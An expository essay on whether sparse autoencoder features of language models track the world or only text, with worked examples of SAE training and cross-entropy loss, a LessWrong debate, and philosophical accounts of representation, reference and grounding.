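# Whether sparse autoencoder features of a language model track the world or only text

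## Language models, sparse autoencoders and the dispute about their features

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. While it does this, its internal state is a long list of numbers that a person can't interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on those numbers to break them into units a person can interpret. Many of the units seem to stand for something, such as gender, a particular bridge, or a bug in code.

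People who follow mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, disagree about what sparse autoencoder features stand for. Some hold that the features track regularities in text, and that this isn't the same as tracking reality. Others reply that the features explain how the model predicts the next word, which is all its basic training rewards, and ask what more "reality" could mean here.

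### From a text to a probability

Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and a series of layers then rewrites these vectors. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a typical layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text. In "Mrs Patel said that", for example, it can move information from the vector at "Mrs" to the vector at "that". An MLP block, a small network of artificial neurons, then works on each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*.

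The model uses the final activation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "she", "he" and "the", with scores of 3, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities would be about 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07.

*Prediction error* is the model's loss on the next token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "she", the error is about 0.20, and if it continues with "he", about 2.20. Training by next-token prediction means running the model over an enormous body of text, measuring this error at every position, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average (the weights are the network's adjustable numbers). These adjustments are called gradient descent.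 For a base model, one that hasn't yet had the further training that makes it a helpful assistant, lowering this error is the only objective, and the loss includes no term for whether Mrs Patel exists.

The neurons of a trained network can rarely be interpreted one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that the main cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well because few of the properties are present at once.

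A toy case from the same study shows that prediction error can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its dataset contains four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there, but three tokens are equally likely the rest of the time, so the average error is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every situation, and the error is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7. So a researcher who wants units that each respond to one situation has to look for them after training, in directions that needn't line up with any neuron.

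### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on other data, such as images, years before they tried them on large language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, at about the same time as Bricken's group. An SAE has one half that takes an activation apart and another that puts it back together.

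The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes one number for each unit in the SAE:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here *W_e* is a matrix with one row per unit, *b_d* and *b_e* are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Each unit is a *latent*, the number *f_i* is its activation value, and a latent "fires" on a token when that value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by taking each latent's direction *d_i*, a vector of length 1, in the amount that the encoder gave:

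$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

There are usually many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block. They trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. With that many directions to choose from, there are endlessly many ways to write the same activation as a sum, so something has to pick one of them. That something is sparsity, and it enters through the loss:

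$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is a penalty on the total activation value of the latents, weighted by λ. Lowering the loss therefore means rebuilding each activation well while keeping most latents at zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this makes sense because a whole dataset may span a huge number of concepts, although any single sentence contains only a few.

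For example, suppose the activation at "that" in the Patel sentence is *x* = (2.2, 2.0, 2.5) and the SAE has five latents. For simplicity, each latent's encoder row equals its direction, *b_d* is zero, and the encoder subtracts 0.2 from every product before the ReLU.

| Latent | Direction | Product with *x* | Activation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | 3.0 |
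| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.28 | 0 |

Two latents fire, and the decoder adds 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) to 3.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to get (2.0, 1.8, 2.4). This differs from the true activation by (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09. If latent 1 tends to fire in texts about a woman and latent 2 in reports of what somebody said, then three numbers that were hard to interpret can be described as a good deal of "woman" and a good deal of "reported speech".

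The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly with values of 2.2, 3.2 and 0.1 for the first three latents. With λ = 0.4, the loss would be 0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.20 for this exact version and 0.09 + 0.4 × 5.0 = 2.09 for the version with two latents. Training would therefore favor the sparser, slightly wrong answer. It would also push the two remaining values a little too low, because the penalty depends on how large each value is as well as on whether it is nonzero.

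A top-k SAE avoids that shrinkage. Its encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed this form for language models because it lets the researcher fix the sparsity directly. With *k* = 2 and no subtraction, the encoder in the example keeps 2.2 and 3.2 and drops the 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01.

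Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing reconstruction error from prediction error, which are easy to confuse. Prediction error measures how far the language model's prediction is from the actual next token, while reconstruction error measures how far the SAE's output is from a vector in the middle of the network. An SAE trained on reconstruction error gets no direct information about which token came next or what the model would have predicted. Bricken and colleagues regard that as useful because researchers can check what the SAE found by looking at its latents' effects on the model's output, which were not used in training it.

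### Latents, features and their labels

The literature uses "feature" for several things. Bricken and colleagues call the directions themselves features. Peng and colleagues use the word for a unit's numerical value and call the corresponding thing in the text a "concept". It is hard to ask what an SAE's units track when the unit and the thing tracked share a name. It's clearer to reserve *latent* for the unit, with its activation value and its direction, and *feature* for the property that somebody claims the latent tracks. Anyone can inspect a latent, but the claim that it tracks a given feature is a hypothesis that can fail in unobvious ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, point out that a latent for mathematics in a small SAE may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one, and they show that such splitting is not robust.

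An SAE's latents come without labels. To name one, people read the texts on which it fires, or another language model does, since there are now far too many latents for people to label. Peng and colleagues describe the usual automatic procedure. A language model receives some texts on which the latent has a high value and some on which it has a low one, and states what the high ones share. To test this answer, a language model marks whether the proposed concept is present in other texts, and the researchers measure how well those marks agree with the latent's actual values. Some of the resulting labels describe spelling and others describe subject matter. Peng and colleagues list both "Something that ends in 'it'" and "Byzantine Empire", the label for a latent that fires on English, French and Spanish passages about that empire.

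A label of this kind can overstate how closely a latent tracks a concept, because it is usually based on the texts where the latent fires most strongly, and the texts where it fires weakly may be quite different. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 Anthropic study of a large commercial model, reported a "code error" latent. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading of that study, objects that this latent also fires on many things that are not errors in code. Shutting a system down whenever the latent fired would therefore cause many false alarms, and raising the threshold would miss real errors. Reading texts also shows a researcher only when a latent fires, not how its firing affects the model. Bricken and colleagues therefore want a good decomposition to identify both the conditions under which a latent fires and its effects on later computation, and they want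 the two to agree.

Three other tools come up throughout the evidence:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to read off a property they have labelled in advance, such as whether a sentence is about a woman.
- *Ablation* means setting a latent to zero, or to its average value, and measuring how the model's output changes.
- *Steering* means raising or lowering a latent or a direction to change what the model writes, as when Anthropic turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction and got a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers.

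SAEs have not done especially well when researchers already know which property they are looking for. Peng and colleagues review a test by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which probes on an SAE's latents did no better than probes on the original activations. This is less surprising given that the latents are computed from the activations and so can't contain information that the activations lack. In another test, by Wu and colleagues, asking a model to bring in a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that the tests don't measure the method's main use, which is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that they had become a valuable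 tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Because no one chooses the concepts that an SAE proposes, it becomes more important to ask what those concepts belong to.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, makes a very general case for scepticism. Its author pictures sunlight shattering the world into ever more pieces: plants and animals, then farmers, bandits and kings, then merchants and bureaucrats. On this view, a king is better understood through the conflict between farmers and bandits than through the molecules of his body, which hold at most thin and scattered information about his role. The author thinks neural networks are in much the same position as the molecules. Through gradient descent, the pieces of the world leave imprints on a network, but these have no reason to gather in one place, so the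 author considers studying weights and activations close to hopeless. The author would rather study how things outside the network, such as the training data, influence it.

(In the comments, the author lays claim to a statistical model called "linear diffusion of sparse lognormals". The blogger tailcalled, in *[LDSL#2] Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, presents a model of the same name as original work, so the two are very probably the same person. The same blog proposes that understanding life takes careful study of individual cases more than statistics, which fits the tone of the post.)

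One commenter pointed out that if the imprints are scattered, an SAE shouldn't find abstract features, because it looks for single directions in the activation at a single token. Yet *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had reported such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The author replied that SAEs find abstract features of words and text, which are different from features that correspond to reality. The author added that the argument was not about abstraction, since sunlight is central to the story and is about as concrete as a concept can be.

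Another commenter did not know what "correspond to reality" would mean. The commenter argued that base models learn by minimising prediction error, and that SAEs do seem to find features that sparsely predict error. Removing a gender feature, for example, changes the probabilities of pronouns. The commenter concluded that SAEs find good examples for the goal of explaining next-word prediction, but did not claim this of every latent. The author replied by asking whether removing the gender feature makes the network lose its ability to talk about *anisogamy*, which is reproduction with two unequal kinds of sex cell, large eggs and small sperm. Biologists use this difference to define female and male.

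The author's reply about words and text somewhat changes the subject. The post claimed that the imprints of the world are scattered across a network, but the reply is about what the latents represent, which is a separate question. A network could spread its representation of a real fact over a thousand places and keep a quirk of English spelling in a single direction. If SAEs find usable directions at all, that counts against the claim about scattering for those features, whatever they track.

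For an SAE, "one spot" can be a direction that spans many neurons. Latent 2 in the worked example has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), which involves two of the three coordinates, and a direction in a real model may involve thousands. Several commenters made versions of this point, and one added an argument for expecting concentration in activations even if the weights are disorganized. A model benefits from distinguishing occasions when some pressure is at work (farmers meeting bandits) from those when it isn't (the tide coming in). Once it can do so, it also benefits from basing further inferences on one shared variable rather than several incomplete copies. This is a good argument that there is something to find, but it applies equally well to a variable for *writing about* farmers and bandits, so it can't settle the question the author's reply raised.

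### World, text or model

Latent 1 in the worked example fires in texts about a woman. There are at least three things it could be tracking.

It could track **a state of the world**, meaning a fact about the thing described that someone could establish without the text, such as a fact about Mrs Patel. A clearer example is a transcript of a board game, where the position on the board follows from the rules, whatever anyone writes about it. A language model that has only read text has access to such facts only through words. Saying that a latent tracks the world therefore has to mean, roughly, that its value stays the same when the wording changes but the fact does not, and changes when the fact changes but the wording stays nearly the same.

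The feature could track **a regularity of text**. In the crudest version, it is token-level and tracks only the presence of particular words, such as "she" or "Mrs". But a regularity of text can be more abstract. The Byzantine latent responds in three languages, so no list of English words accounts for it, yet a sceptic can still say that it follows a topic people write about. Evidence that a feature is abstract is therefore not automatically evidence that it tracks the world.

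Or it could track **a variable that the model itself computes with**, a quantity that later layers use to set the odds of "she" against "he". Bricken and colleagues give separate requirements for showing that a network has *learned* a property of its data and for showing that it is *using* the property to produce a given output. A latent may fire reliably on some kind of text without corresponding to anything the model uses. Suppose that a model handles animals entirely through a few dozen attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Its activations for giraffes will then resemble one another, and a large enough SAE may well devote a latent to giraffes, although no later step in the model uses "giraffe" as such. When choosing their method, Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.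 An SAE's encoder resembles the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as capable as they are, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models supported the first view.

The three candidates don't exclude one another. A latent that follows the position on a game board may also follow a pattern in the transcripts, and the model may use it to predict the next move. But the candidates require different evidence, and on LessWrong the two sides were mostly discussing different ones. The pronoun result is evidence about the model, because removing the latent changes the predictions, while the author's denial is about the world. Both could be right, since removing a latent that tracked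 only the habits of English prose would also change the pronouns.

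## What it could mean for a feature to correspond to reality

On LessWrong, the commenter who defended sparse autoencoders was unsure what "features that correspond to reality" would mean. The post's author comes closest to an answer in another reply, which separates four things that a representation of kings could be about:

1. the root cause of kings, which the author takes to be conflict between farmers and bandits
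2. the whole of a king, including his effects on the kingdom
3. the king's material manifestation, down to his molecules
4. symbols for kings, such as the word "king"

The author has no doubt that language models represent the symbols, and finds it plausible that an SAE would find a direction that correlates with language about farmers and bandits. Models can also describe how physical things behave, so in some sense they must contain some knowledge of them. But such descriptions run over many tokens, and the author doubts that anything in the model represents the material king, meaning his body. Models may represent the root cause, the conflicts between farmers and bandits, as separate events, though in the author's view not deeply enough to derive what followed from them. The author denies outright that a model represents the whole of a king, because the king's effects had broken up into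 many pieces by the time of training and the model received only some of them. The model may have an embedding of the phrase "the king's effect on the kingdom", but the author considers that superficial.

A commenter asked whether humans represent the whole of a king. The author replied that many, perhaps most, don't, but that it isn't hard to learn to. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because if most people who talk sensibly about kings lack such a representation, its absence doesn't show that a language model is out of touch with reality.

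The demand about root causes still holds despite the objection, and researchers can test it by checking whether one variable in the model drives many of the consequences that a single cause has in the world. The author proposes roughly this test for anisogamy by asking whether the latent that changes the model's pronouns also matters when the model writes about eggs and sperm.

Philosophers who study representation usually require less. Their work supplies four standards a latent could meet: its value correlates with a fact about the world, the model uses that correlation, the latent can misrepresent the world, and the latent refers to the thing itself.

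### Correlation with a fact

A tree's rings carry information about its age because the number of rings varies lawfully with age. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished this *natural information* from representation. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains, natural information exists throughout the physical world and needs no mind. By this standard, a latent corresponds to the fact that Mrs Patel is a woman if, over many texts about real people, its value varies with whether the person is a woman.

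Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this standard into a test that researchers can run on a language model. It starts from the mutual information between a property *Z* and the activation *h*:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

*H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and *H(Z | h)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't measure *H(Z | h)* directly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it, so subtracting that loss from *H(Z)* gives a minimum for the information. Suppose half the people in a set of texts are women, which makes *H(Z)* one bit. If a probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits on a large set of new texts, the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits about who is a woman.

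However, Harding defines *Z* as a property of the model's input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. If people label the sentences by reading them, a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about how the sentences present a person. Showing that they carry information about the actual person requires labels from another source, such as a civil register. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate Harding's criteria without making this distinction. They require activations to correspond to features of the input data "(and hence the external world)". The LessWrong author rejects this inference from the input data to the world. The inference is often safe, because most texts about a real woman present her as one, but its reliability depends on the texts.

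The register also has to record the right property. "Woman" can refer to a person's social role, her legal status or the kind of sex cell her body produces. Pronouns mostly follow social role, while anisogamy concerns sex cells. Social role and sex cell type go together often enough for one latent to correlate with both, so a result about "gender" means little until the researcher says which property the labels record. Social roles are as real as egg cells, so a latent could correspond to one real property and not the other.

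Correlation is such an easy standard that even a latent that fired only on the word "she" would meet it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that every effect carries information about its cause. If carrying information were enough for representation, the concept of representation would explain almost nothing.

### Use of the correlation

One remedy is to require that the system use the information. The philosopher Shea describes a family of theories in which internal states represent if they have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and take part in internal processes that serve some task. In the Patel example, the latent's correlation with women would have to be part of why the model gives "she" a high probability.

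Harding proposes to test this by changing the activation so that probes for the property give less certain predictions, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. The researcher then checks whether the model's output gets worse. The probes have to be plausible stand-ins for the model's later layers, or they may pick up information that the model can't use.

Changing one piece of information in a model without changing others is difficult. In one of Harding's illustrations, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT uses information about which nouns are singular, erases this information, and finds that the difference in probability disappears. But if the erasure also scrambled the information that "man" is the subject of the sentence,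 the result wouldn't show that BERT was using grammatical number. Setting a gender latent to zero carries the same risk, because its direction may also hold information about names, or about whether the sentence concerns a person.

The commenter's pronoun result shows that the model used some information carried by the latent. That information could be that the person is a woman or only that the word "Mrs" came earlier, and the result doesn't show which.

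Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less able to explain what a model does. But naming the task helps with the anisogamy question, which is, in effect, whether a model uses the same information to choose pronouns as it does to discuss reproduction. If it doesn't, the model handles the two tasks separately, and it remains open whether it handles either by tracking the world.

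### The possibility of being wrong

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. For example, the information a tree ring carries about the tree's age can't be false. A rock and a thermometer both carry information, but only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, so only the thermometer can show it wrongly.

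Suppose a newspaper reports on a Dr Patel, who is a woman, without mentioning her gender, and a model continues the report with "he". If a latent that normally fires for men fired at "Dr", it seems right to call the latent wrong about her. In a similar case invented by Harding, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient "she was unwell", and names the patient when asked who was unwell. When the pronoun is "he", it names the doctor, possibly because it represents the doctor as male.

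To test such an explanation, Harding would move the activation towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, the activation was misrepresenting the input. For Dr Patel, the researcher would move the activation towards "woman" and see whether "she" becomes more likely. Harding's story about the unnamed doctor has no true label to move towards, because the story doesn't determine the doctor's gender and the doctor exists only in the story.

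Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a lower bar. A property meets it if researchers can copy activations from a text that has the property into the model's processing of a text that doesn't, and predictably make the model more likely to treat the second text as having it. A successful steering experiment would show much the same thing. If a researcher turned up a gender latent until the model wrote "she" about a man, that would show that people can cause an error, but not whether the model ever makes this error by itself, or whether the error concerns the man or only the text about him.

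Errors are easiest to identify when the task itself defines the right answers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network for a task called hierarchical equality, in which the network receives two pairs of items and must decide whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. One internal variable encodes whether two faces show the same expression. When part of a faulty network treats two different inputs as the same, it's natural to call this a misrepresentation, which may help explain the network's wrong answer.

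Outside such tasks it can be hard to tell an error from a correct response to something else. Imagine a latent that fires for women and for male nurses. One could describe it as a latent for women that is wrong about male nurses, or as a latent for "woman or nurse" that is never wrong. The correlations alone don't favor either description.

Dretske's solution was that a state's meaning is set during a period of learning, so that later departures from it count as errors. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* locates the main difficulty for his account at this step. The solution is especially hard to apply to a language model because its training text contained mistakes and fiction throughout, so there was never a period when the latent's direction was active only for real women.

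Ruth Millikan and others appeal to a different kind of history. They hold that a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it still exists, and Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt this theory. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood and so kept animals alive long enough to reproduce. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they fail when a person looks at the Kanizsa triangle, which seems to have edges where none exist.

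To apply this theory to a language model, we have to ask what gradient descent kept a direction for. In a base model, the immediate answer is predicting the next token. If a "woman" feature is active when the text mentions a male nurse, that counts as a success whenever the text goes on to say "she", even if the text is wrong. This is the best philosophical support for the sceptic's side, since it defines errors by the text and not by the world. The reply has to be that the most efficient way to predict so many texts is often to track what they are about, which is a claim about training and needs its own evidence.

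*Representation in large language models* drops the requirement of misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behavior by itself. That may be reasonable for a general definition, but errors are the most useful cases for deciding whether a feature tracks text or the world, because the two differ where the text is mistaken.

### Reference to the thing itself

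People can talk about things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence falsely credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he is still talking about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone.

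This relation between a word and the thing it is about is *reference*. Unlike the other three standards, it doesn't require the speaker to get anything right. If a model writes that females produce the smaller sex cells, and its word "females" refers, then it has made a false statement about females. If the word doesn't refer, the model has only produced a string that a reader can interpret as such a statement.

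Mandelkern and Linzen take their account of reference from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, a chain of use that runs back through a community of speakers to the man. Experts can also help fix what a word refers to. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "elm" they still refer to elms, because they defer to people who can.

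In Putnam's Twin Earth example, a planet is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on one planet and to XYZ on the other. Suppose that engineers on each planet train a model on the same sequence of words and get identical networks. The activations would be identical, an SAE would find the same latents in both networks, and every ablation would have the same effect. But if the networks' states refer at all, they refer to different liquids. So experiments on a network's internals can't establish what its latents refer to without facts about where its training text came from.

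### The arguments about grounding

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains symbols with other symbols. A system that has only such entries, and handles them only by their shape, never connects a symbol to a thing. Harnad concluded that any meaning in such a system comes from its human interpreters, unless its symbols connect to sensory representations.

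The argument is weakest where it infers what a system's states are *connected* with from what the system has *access* to. Luke's only access to Peano is one false sentence, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name. Events also shape ordinary text much more than they shape a dictionary. For example, narratives tend to present events in the order they happened. Harnad's remedy does not solve the problem as he posed it either. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a sensory representation is itself a representation, so its connection to the world still needs explaining.

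Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on neighboring islands exchange messages over a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people. It has never encountered a coconut or learned that the signals mean anything. Bender and Koller argue that if the octopus has only patterns among signals, its replies mean something only to the islanders, and that a language model is in the same position.

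Bender and Koller also thought that the octopus would give itself away if somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. This prediction now looks wrong, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the octopus goes undetected, so the argument rests only on the intuition that its messages are empty. Bender and Koller define meaning through what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus seems to lack such intentions. But a signal can carry information about coconuts without anyone intending it to, so the story is at most an argument against meaning in their sense and doesn't rule out correlation or use.

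Coelho Mollo and Millière call the language-model version of the question the *vector grounding problem*. It is the problem of how vectors, which a model handles only as numbers, can refer to things in the world. They distinguish five relations that people call grounding. A representation of dogs can connect to dogs themselves, to images of dogs, to words such as "pet" and "furry", to another speaker's concept of a dog, or to a store of facts about dogs. They argue that only the connection to dogs themselves solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another.

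Their own argument has three premises:

- An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, has the function of doing so, and the system uses it for that reason.
- A language model's states carry information about the world through the people who wrote its training text.
- Training gives some of these states the function of carrying that information.

The premise about information can hold even when the connection is indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because others passed the information on. The premise about function is harder to defend, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments for it. The first is that after pretraining, developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, and if the judges rank answers by factual accuracy, this training strengthens states that help the model get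 facts right. The second is that next-token prediction can have a similar effect where the text follows strictly from some underlying state, as in the transcript of a board game. They expect this only in limited domains.

The argument about later training has two weaknesses. First, judges reward what they believe is accurate. If they share a misconception about female biology, the training strengthens states that follow the misconception, and on a theory that derives function from history, it's hard to see why those states would have the function of tracking the biology. Second, the argument doesn't cover the base models in the LessWrong dispute, which haven't had this training. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objected that a fairly marginal adjustment shouldn't decide whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning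 doesn't depend on how impressive its output is, since quite simple animals have meaningful internal states. This answers Grindrod, but it doesn't solve the problem of the judges' misconceptions.

They also accept that if an untrained network had, by chance, exactly the same weights as a trained one, its states would refer to nothing until it had some learning history. As with Twin Earth, no experiment on the activations could tell the two networks apart.

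Mandelkern and Linzen avoid the question of function. They argue that a model's input consists of words with histories, and that these histories can make the model's own words refer if the model belongs to the community that uses them. They acknowledge that the weak point is whether it does belong. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

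They end with Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely from a text screen. Izzy does seem able to refer to Peano, but he is human, and most readers will assume he has the intentions that a language model may lack. His case is a good answer to the octopus argument because it shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but it can't show that a language model is able to refer.

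Mandelkern and Linzen's argument concerns the words a model produces, so even if they are right, little follows about SAE latents. A word could refer to women even if no latent in the model did. Reference is also too easily achieved to settle what the LessWrong author had in mind. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "she" would refer to women even in a model whose only gender latent fired on that word and nothing else.

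### Whether a feature must track either text or the world

A feature can correlate with both text and reality, so if correlation is the standard, the author's reply about "abstract features of words and text" wrongly suggests that a feature tracks only one or the other. It is still hard to find out which of the two a latent follows, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 1,000 news reports, each about a different person, and a civil register records each person's sex. Half of the people are women. In 900 reports, gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" agree with the register. Another 60 have no gendered words, but details such as a pregnancy make the person's sex clear. In the last 40, the reporter used the wrong pronoun by mistake. The table shows how many people each of three possible latents would classify correctly, if the first is right half the time when a report has no gendered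 words.

| What the latent follows | 900 reports that agree | 60 without gendered words | 40 with the wrong pronoun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 900 | 30 | 0 | 930 |
| The person as the report presents them | 900 | 60 | 0 | 960 |
| The person's sex, which the model has learned from other texts | 900 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |

All three latents carry information about the world, but all three could come from training on text alone, and a model could use any of them to predict "she". An ordinary probe experiment would give them scores of 93, 96 and 100 percent, and a researcher who saw only one of these scores might well report a "gender feature". The 40 mistaken reports separate the last latent from the others. They also show why that latent is at a disadvantage in next-token prediction, since it is right about the person and would therefore predict the wrong pronoun for the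 rest of the report. To be right about both the person and the pronoun, a model would have to keep track of the person and the reporter's mistake separately.

A model that has read only text can't have more information about a person than its training text and prompt together contain. If every text about Dr Patel made the same mistake and no other clue revealed it, a latent could be right on that point only by luck. A historian who has only written sources faces the same limit and can still be right or wrong about the past.

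Ruyant takes a more careful sceptical position in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a language model as a whole doesn't directly represent the world but a class of appropriate text, which its makers construct. This may well be true even if some parts of the model do represent the world. For example, a program that predicted tomorrow's newspapers would be a model of newspapers, but on election night it would do much better with an internal variable for who had won.

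The LessWrong author seems to accept more of this than the reply about words and text suggests. In a later comment, the author adds that some fragments of reality reach the network directly and others through human knowledge, and that their scattered traces together form a channel "highly reflective of the true feature of reality". On this account, information about the world does get into the model. The author denies only that it takes a simple form there, such as a single direction that an SAE could find.

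## What next-token prediction rewards a model for representing

Whether a model would represent such information in a simple form depends partly on what its training rewards. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so we can work out how much a variable such as "this person is a woman" improves its predictions, and whether training favors one such variable over several.

### The loss and the ideal predictor

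Let *p(y | x)* be how often the token *y* really follows the context *x* in the kind of text that a model trains on, and *q(y | x)* the probability that the model gives it. Averaging the prediction error over all contexts and tokens gives the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln q(y\mid x)$$

The loss is measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. It is lowest when *q* equals *p* in every context, but even then it isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A model that reached this minimum would reproduce the patterns in its training text exactly, including any common mistakes about female biology.

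To predict text as well as possible, a language model has to distinguish two contexts exactly when they lead to different probabilities for the whole rest of the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) takes this principle from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems. One of its examples is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose a reader doesn't know where in the cycle the text began. After "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the reader can't tell whether the last 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 in the "01" case, while in the "10" case it is 1 with a probability of 0.75. A predictor that treated the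 two contexts alike could still predict the next digit as well as possible, but it would predict the following digit less accurately.

The principle holds strictly for a network that must carry everything it needs in a single state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in theory work out the difference between "01" and "10" later, when it matters. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that a transformer needs this information somewhere in its layers at each position.

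Facts about the world affect next-token prediction only through what people write. An ideal predictor need not represent a fact that never changes the probability of any continuation, or separate two facts that always change the text in the same way. Mrs Patel's sex affects pronouns, words for relatives and medical details, so an ideal predictor would have to track it, or at least whatever part of it shows in writing.

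### What a gender variable is worth

Suppose a text introduces a person who is equally likely to be a woman or a man, and then gives a name that raises the probability of "woman" to 0.98. When a pronoun follows, it is "she" 95 percent of the time for a woman and 5 percent of the time for a man, and otherwise "he" (the pronoun sometimes refers to somebody else). A model that ignores the name gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5, and its expected loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that uses the name gives "she" a probability of

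$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

and its expected loss is

$$-0.932\ln 0.932 - 0.068\ln 0.068 \approx 0.248$$

The name therefore lowers the loss on each such pronoun by about 0.445 nats. Knowing the person's sex for certain would lower it only a little further, to about 0.199.

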